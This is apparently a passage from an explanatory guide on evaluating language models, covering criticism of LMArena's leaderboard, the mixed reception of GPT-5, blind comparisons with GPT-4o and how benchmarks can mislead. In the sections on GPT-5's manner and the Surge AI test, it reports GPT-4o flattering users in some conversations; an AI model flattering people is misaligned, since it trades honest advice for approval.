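Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the models tested are equally good. If a company tests 27 identical models, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points from the true value, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the models differ, the company also finds out which one voters like best. Users benefit if the company releases that same model, but the company still has an advantage over a rival that tested only one.

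Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain this way, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The company running the site, then called LMArena, objected that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the original simulation drew scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from luck at only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argues that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform's technical reply, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions.

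LMArena's estimate is more relevant to selection by luck, but 11 points can still decide which model comes first when the leaders are close. New votes correct the error only gradually. If the site keeps the early votes, a score that is 11 points too high will still be about 5 points too high after it receives as many new votes.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, since a 17-point gap implies a win rate of only about 52%. But the experiment shows that a model can gain several places by luck alone.

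The other main criticism was that some companies received far more votes than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest share for a model from the smaller firm Reka was 3.3%. Extra votes make a rating more precise without raising it, but companies can also use the prompts that come with those votes to tune their models to Arena's visitors.

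To test the effect of such tuning, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how far a model would rise in the public ranking. But the researchers saw limited benefits on other tasks, which is still good evidence that a model can improve on Arena-style requests without improving as much elsewhere.

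LMArena also disputed the share of votes that went to open models, saying it was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with public weights but more restrictive licences brings their total to about 39%.

The platform said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison thought this missed the point, because companies could still submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score. A related problem had already arisen with Llama 4, when Meta entered a version that the platform described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The platform said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the site.

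### What the platform has changed

Arena has since addressed several of the criticisms. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to comparisons involving models that appear often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September it started removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version.

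Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model typically has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and a public list records retired models. Companies may still test several private versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score, so their main complaint still applies. Reweighting does not solve this problem, because it corrects for how often a model appears, not for which scores a company chose to keep.

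Arena also now reports a "rank spread", the best and worst positions a model could hold given the confidence intervals. Suppose a model's interval runs from 1,440 to 1,460. One rival's interval lies entirely above it, two others overlap it, and the rest lie below. The model's rank spread is then 2 to 4. This method is cautious, because two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly.

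In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation to correct for both biases, and warned that scores might shift slightly as it included the earlier votes. Anyone comparing a model's April and June ratings should therefore check the changelog, or instead compare two models within the same edition of the ranking.

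## Reading the result when impressions, votes and benchmarks disagree

Suppose the insurance company's judges prefer the new model in 60% of decisive votes, but the staff who use it every day say that nothing has improved. Both may be right, because the judges compared the new model's drafts with the old model's, while the staff may be comparing it with what they expected or with an assistant they use at home.

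GPT-5 did well on benchmarks when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, but New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected these reactions in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* and argued that the critics were making the wrong comparison.

### How large a step GPT-5 was

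The size of the step to GPT-5 depends on which earlier model it is compared with. The table uses Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. The last column divides GPT-5's lead over the earlier model by the time between their releases.

| Earlier OpenAI model | Released | Score | GPT-5's lead (points) | Lead per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 24.2 | 10 |
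| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 | 17 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 | 11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 9 |

Someone who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gained about seven times as many points as someone who moved from o3. GPT-5 led o3 by 2.9 points, but o3 was only 16 weeks old, so the lead works out to about 9 points a year, close to the average pace since GPT-4. That yearly figure is very rough because the gap is short and the uncertainty ranges for o3 (144.4 to 153.0) and GPT-5 (147.3 to 156.3) overlap heavily.

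GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 21.2 points, but o3 already led it by 18.3. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ordinary users could hardly tell from the names that these models were stronger than GPT-4o. Lovely points out that OpenAI could have named the reasoning model it announced in December 2024 GPT-5. People would then have compared "GPT-5" with much weaker models, and the same progress might have impressed them more.

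He mainly objects that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals from the previous few months, although they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Comparing whole generations is fairer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that this time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

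The second jump was smaller than the first, but it also took less time, and on these figures the pace had not slowed. The first was a 36-fold increase, or about 5.2 doublings in 34 months, which is 6.6 months per doubling. The second was a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings in 29 months, which is 6.2 months per doubling.

Neither calculation shows what a particular ChatGPT user gained. Epoch AI's score is for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which it says was tested at high effort. But ChatGPT also answered many requests with GPT-5 Chat, which does not reason before answering. A person who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Chat may have gained much less than 21.2 points.

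### What users of GPT-4o lost

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. Within hours, users complained that the new model was cold and robotic, according to VentureBeat. More than 4,000 people soon signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after about a day and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its release notes.

Some of these users had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a therapist. Others mainly objected to losing the choice of models. One subscriber who cancelled had used different models for different purposes. Losing that choice would have been a reasonable complaint even if GPT-5 had given better answers, and loss aversion would have made the removal feel worse.

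Users were also right that the model's manner had changed. OpenAI had deliberately reduced flattery, from 14.5% of responses to under 6% by its own measure. Whether a user saw this as an improvement may have depended on whether they wanted frank advice or encouragement.

Lovely also mentions technical bugs at launch and confusion about which model was answering, now that ChatGPT chose between versions of GPT-5 automatically.

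### Blind votes between GPT-4o and GPT-5

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat without telling judges which was which. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations about personal matters, such as sensitive life advice or a bad day they wanted to vent about, and left out science, mathematics and advanced reasoning. Judges preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 Chat in 43%, and called 9% a tie.

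Surge AI's numbers do not support its conclusion that judges had a "clear preference" for GPT-4o. The percentages correspond to about 408 votes for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o won 53% of decisive votes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 56%, and a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.13.

The result makes a large win for GPT-5 Chat very unlikely in conversations of this kind, since its true share of decisive votes was plausibly between 44% and 51%. It does not show how the reasoning version, which scored 21 points above GPT-4o on the index, would have done.

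Judges also noticed differences that the near-tie doesn't show. They marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. They found both models robotic more than half the time, but GPT-5 more so. Some liked GPT-5's follow-up questions and thought GPT-4o seemed to want to end the conversation by comparison. One judge preferred GPT-5's practical suggestions to GPT-4o's reassurance, while another felt only GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind the request.

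An anonymous developer built a website where anyone could take a similar test. Visitors saw 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers and found out afterwards which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but it gave no count, and people chose whether to post. A single visitor's result also meant little, since even someone who picked GPT-5 in all five rounds of the shortest test would get a p-value of 6%.

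The developer had told both models to write briefly and without formatting, because their usual styles would have identified them. That made the blind comparison fairer but removed some of the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers valued. In Surge AI's test, the models kept their usual styles, and GPT-4o's frequent emojis may have let some judges recognise it. Either difference could have biased the results slightly, but both tests are also consistent with a tie.

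Neither test could measure what people lose when a companion they have talked to for months changes. The judges were mostly reacting to new answers from a model they could not identify. So the near-tie does not show that the people who missed GPT-4o were wrong, but it makes it unlikely that most other people would share their view.

### When the stronger model loses votes

Votes and benchmarks disagreed sharply about the reasoning version of GPT-5. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by votes that users cast during ordinary chats. After an adjustment for style, GPT-5 Chat shared first place. The reasoning version ranked lower the more effort it put into reasoning: 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high.

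Scale AI then asked people to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. Some of the results, next to the index scores, are:

| Opponent | Opponent's index score | GPT-5's lead on the index | GPT-5's share of votes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | 12.5 | 31% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.3 | 5.7 | 26% | 82 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 45% | 69 |

The result against o3 could be a tie, because its confidence interval runs from about 33% to 57%. The losses to GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 are too large to be due to chance. It is unclear from the account whether voters could see the models' names, so reputation may have influenced the votes.

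Scale AI points out that OpenAI had designed this version for programmers and for agents that carry out long tasks. But GPT-5 did no better on programming questions alone. This may be because people in a chat judge a program by reading the answer, whereas a benchmark runs the code. We can't tell from the votes whether the disliked answers were less accurate, harder to read or both.

Experts could check the same answers for errors without seeing the votes. If GPT-5's answers were correct more often, the voters were probably rewarding presentation. If GPT-5 made just as many errors, its advantage on the benchmark did not carry over to these questions.

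### OpenAI's side-by-side answers

Soon after the launch, OpenAI published a page showing how five of its models answered the same prompts: GPT-1, GPT-2, text-davinci-001 (an early version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions), GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone could see that the earliest models' answers barely made sense and that the latest models' answers did.

Hacker News readers, in a discussion preserved on Frontpage, objected to the choice of models. OpenAI had left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and one reader called the jump from early GPT-4 to GPT-5 "a bit disingenuous". Leaving out GPT-4o hides the comparison that many ChatGPT users cared about most, but it doesn't greatly exaggerate GPT-5's progress in capability, because GPT-4o was only 3 points above GPT-4 on the index. The omission of o3 does greatly exaggerate that progress, because a reader might credit GPT-5 with almost all the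 gains made over 29 months.

Readers also disagreed about quality. One prompt asked for a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient. Several people preferred text-davinci-001's story, which they found timid and strange, to GPT-5's polished one. Others noticed that GPT-5 had written exactly 50 words, while one reader lost count of the older model's words at around 80. People can reach opposite verdicts on the same two answers depending on whether they want the instructions followed or an interesting story.

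The page is more useful for showing the large change since GPT-1 than for measuring a recent change, because OpenAI chose the prompts, showed one answer from each model and displayed the models' names.

### Hidden, narrow or faster progress

Seven months before GPT-5, Lovely (2025) argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that people noticed little progress because AI was improving mostly at specialist work that few people do. In June 2023, the best model barely beat guessing on the hardest set of doctorate-level science questions. By September 2024, o1 had overtaken human experts on them. Someone who asks for recipes would notice none of this, but would still see chatbots make silly mistakes.

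Some progress can be hard to notice even in everyday use. OpenAI claimed that, with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. If, for illustration, 10% of GPT-4o's answers contained an error, 5.5% of GPT-5's would. Over 40 answers, a user would get about two with errors instead of four, and would hardly notice the difference even after checking every answer.

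Lovely's explanation can account for any impression that AI has barely improved, even a correct one, so it needs evidence from people who do the specialist work. In early 2025 that evidence was poor. Time later removed his article's reference to a paper that MIT has since retracted, and METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the reaction to GPT-5. His argument has three steps:

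1. GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved because companies trained larger models on more text, which made them better at almost everything.
2. After GPT-4, this method brought smaller gains, so companies turned to further training on particular kinds of task.
3. The new method raises scores on those tasks without the broad gains that people had noticed before.

On this view, the muted reaction was informative, because a broadly better model should have impressed people with many different uses. Newport quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had not heard many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models. But Obsolete reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that business demand had doubled after GPT-5's release. Both men had a stake in the argument, and neither statement measures how well the model worked.

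The reaction is weak evidence of a plateau, because people would probably have been disappointed either way. OpenAI had raised expectations enormously, and many of the keenest users already had o3. Suppose a muted reaction was 90% likely if broad progress had stalled and 60% likely if it had not. Someone who initially put the chance of a stall at 50% should then raise it only to 60%, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6).

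Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested directly whether the pace of progress had changed. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted the following months. They found acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit for all three was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models.

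They found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. A single rising line fitted the results best, so models were still improving at a steady rate. Only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. This partly supports Newport. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks. The two lines also make the cause look more certain than it is, since Epoch AI elsewhere dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

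### What happened after GPT-5

AI kept improving on these measures after Newport asked whether it might stay about as good as it was "for a while". Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026. Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 that autumn without taking the lead, so the top score had risen at least 16 points above GPT-5's in about 14 months.

GPT-5 was close to the trend. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Starting from o1-mini's score of 136.6 that month, a rise of 14 points a year gives about 149 when GPT-5 came out and about 165 by October 2026. The disappointment of August 2025 therefore did not mark a turning point.

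Newport's point about narrow gains has held up better. The index and METR's tests still consist mostly of work with checkable answers, so the higher scores do not show that AI improved as much at advising a friend or writing a story.

Tests of specialists have lent support to Lovely's explanation. In METR's 2026 pilot, people using Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast on one research task as people using Opus 4.6, a gain that most chatbot users would never have seen.

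The evidence is consistent with AI continuing to improve, but faster at some kinds of work than others. A manager can't tell from mathematics scores or the mood at a product launch whether AI has become better at handling complaint letters.

### How a benchmark can mislead

A benchmark can also make progress look smaller than it is. MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from law to genetics, was once a standard measure of language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%.

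GPT-4 scored more than 42 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, but any successor could gain only about 7 more, however good it was. A test with so little room left is saturated. A New Scientist reporter had cited MMLU to Lovely as evidence that gains were shrinking, along with HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

GPT-4 gained 67 points on HumanEval, and GPT-5 gained 26 more. But GPT-5 failed only 6.6% of the problems, a fifth of GPT-4's 33%. The same results look like a slowdown when measured in points gained and a large improvement when measured in failures, and neither measure is the only correct one. For a buyer, the value of the improvement depends on what the remaining failures cost. If an employee has to correct each one by hand, a fivefold reduction matters a great deal.

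METR's time horizon becomes imprecise when models solve its hardest tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The apparent leap in early 2026 may therefore be partly luck, though the low end of that interval, 5 hours, is still longer than METR's estimate of about 3 hours for GPT-5.

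Benchmarks can exaggerate progress if a model's training data included the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60, or 68%. Flawed questions limit how high a model can score without memorisation, so a score well above that limit, such as 98% on MMLU, would suggest that the model had memorised even the wrong answers in the answer key.

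SWE-bench Verified, a test that Lovely relies on heavily, is exposed to this problem. It asks models to fix real faults in public software projects, and the original fixes are online, where companies gathering training data can find them. The best score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in the year before his first article. Much of that rise may reflect real improvement, but the score alone can't show how much came from models memorising the fixes. Lovely also mentions METR research in which code that passed automated tests still needed considerable work before anyone could use it.

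Flawed tests can make the opposite error and reject a correct solution because it differs from the expected one. Two checks help to find these faults:

- Give the model new problems of similar difficulty, written after its training ended. A sharp fall suggests that it had memorised some of the old ones.
- Have an expert read a sample of passes and failures. Wrong passes inflate the score, and wrong failures lower it.

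A benchmark score also leaves out the price of using the model. Obsolete puts the cost of processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5. Willison notes that OpenAI more recently priced GPT-6.2 Astra at 80% of what GPT-6 Astra had cost.

### People who use different AI

People sometimes disagree because they are talking about different products. In an April 2026 post copied by Thread Reader, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described a growing gap between two groups. Many people had tried free ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it, while others paid for the newest models and gave them long programming tasks.

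According to The Decoder, Karpathy's second group used models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 inside harnesses like Codex and Claude Code. They could watch an AI reorganise a whole program, while the first group shared videos of a voice assistant failing at simple questions. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other.

ChatGPT's voice mode was much weaker than many people assumed. Willison (2026) pointed out that it still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 27 points higher than the original GPT-4o. Two people using AI in the same week could therefore be using models that differ more in capability than GPT-4 and GPT-5 do.

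In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi quotes an early user of GPT-5 who similarly observed that many people had never seen what AI could do because they had stayed with GPT-4o and didn't know from the names which other models were better. For them, GPT-5's automatic choice of model could have been a larger change than the model itself.

These observations come from enthusiasts, not surveys. In a small poll of business users hosted by the research firm Gartner, 48% of the 53 participants thought GPT-5 was better than earlier versions, 33% found it about the same and 8% somewhat worse. One security chief said the reasoning version made him wait about a minute for answers that were no better. Participants chose to respond, and the poll did not compare free and paying users, so it can't confirm Karpathy's account.

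A company can test whether access explains a disagreement among its staff. It can record which product, model and plan each person uses and when they last tried a different one, then ask everyone to judge the same pairs of answers with the model names hidden. If people who use the free assistant choose the stronger model as often as people who use the paid one, they can see the improvement when they are shown it. If they choose differently, the groups may want different things from an answer.

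Separate results for each kind of work are equally important. Suppose the new model wins 60% of votes on policy questions but only 40% on letters of condolence. With equal numbers of votes on each, the overall result is a tie, even though the company would do better to use the new model for policy questions and the old one for letters.

### Patterns and further tests

Together, impressions, blind votes and benchmarks narrow the possible explanations. "Any" in the table means the explanation does not depend on that result.

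| Users' impression of the new version | Blind comparison with the old one | Benchmarks | Likeliest explanation | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Clear win | Any | Adaptation | Repeat the comparison with requests from users' own recent work |
| Worse | Tie | Any | A raised standard | Have users re-rate old answers that they once accepted |
| Better | Tie | Any | The label | Show some judges the true names and others swapped names |
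| Any | Tie | Higher | Tasks too easy, gains elsewhere or a flawed benchmark | Try harder requests, other kinds of work and new benchmark questions |
| Any | Clear loss | Higher | A style readers dislike, or strengths they can't see | Have experts check the answers for errors |
| Worse | Clear loss | Same or lower | A real decline | Run the paired test on fixed tasks |
| Better | Clear win | Same | A saturated benchmark | Use a harder benchmark |

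A tie based on few votes is weak evidence that two models are equally good. If each model wins 70 of 140 decisive votes, the confidence interval for each model's win rate runs from 42% to 58%, so one model could still have a useful lead. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side takes about 380 independent decisive votes.

If users notice no change but the new version clearly wins in direct comparisons, they may have got used to better answers, or they may be doing work on which it is no better. Repeating the comparison on their own recent requests helps to distinguish these explanations. If the new version wins there too, it is more likely that users have got used to better answers. It is more likely still if they now rate the old answers lower than they did at the time.

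When users think a model has got worse but a blind comparison with the older version ends in a tie, there are several possible causes. If users now reject old answers that they once accepted, their standards have probably risen. If they still accept those answers, the team should look at what the blind test left out. The product may have a fault that a test through the API would miss, as happened with Claude Code, or users may now be asking for harder things.

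Offering the old version again for a few weeks also helps. Users whose standards have risen should soon find fault with the old version too, while those who remain happier with it miss something specific about it. GPT-4o's admirers fit the second group better, because they asked for the model back and still wanted it after OpenAI had restored it.

When a new version seems better but ties with the old one in a blind test, its name is a plausible reason for the impression. The team can check by showing judges labelled drafts from both versions, then swapping the labels. If judges still prefer whichever draft has the newer label, the name is affecting their choice. If the labels don't affect their choice, the improvement may be in something the blind test hid, such as speed, which the team should measure directly.

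A blind tie with higher benchmark scores takes more work to explain. The insurance company could proceed as follows:

1. Look at how many drafts judges found good enough to send. If they accepted nearly all the drafts from both models, the requests were probably too easy to show a difference.
2. Repeat the comparison with harder complaints, chosen without looking at how either model had answered them. A clear win would mean that the new model helps with difficult cases.
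3. If the result is still a tie, test other work that the benchmark covers, such as checking figures in a spreadsheet. A win there would show that the model improved at something other than letters.
4. If the models tie on that work too, give both of them new questions like those in the benchmark. If the newer model's lead disappears, its published score probably owed something to memorised answers or faulty questions.

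If the new model still leads on the new questions, the benchmark measures a real skill that the company doesn't need for the work it tested. The company then has no reason to pay more for the new model, though repeating the comparison makes sense when its work changes.
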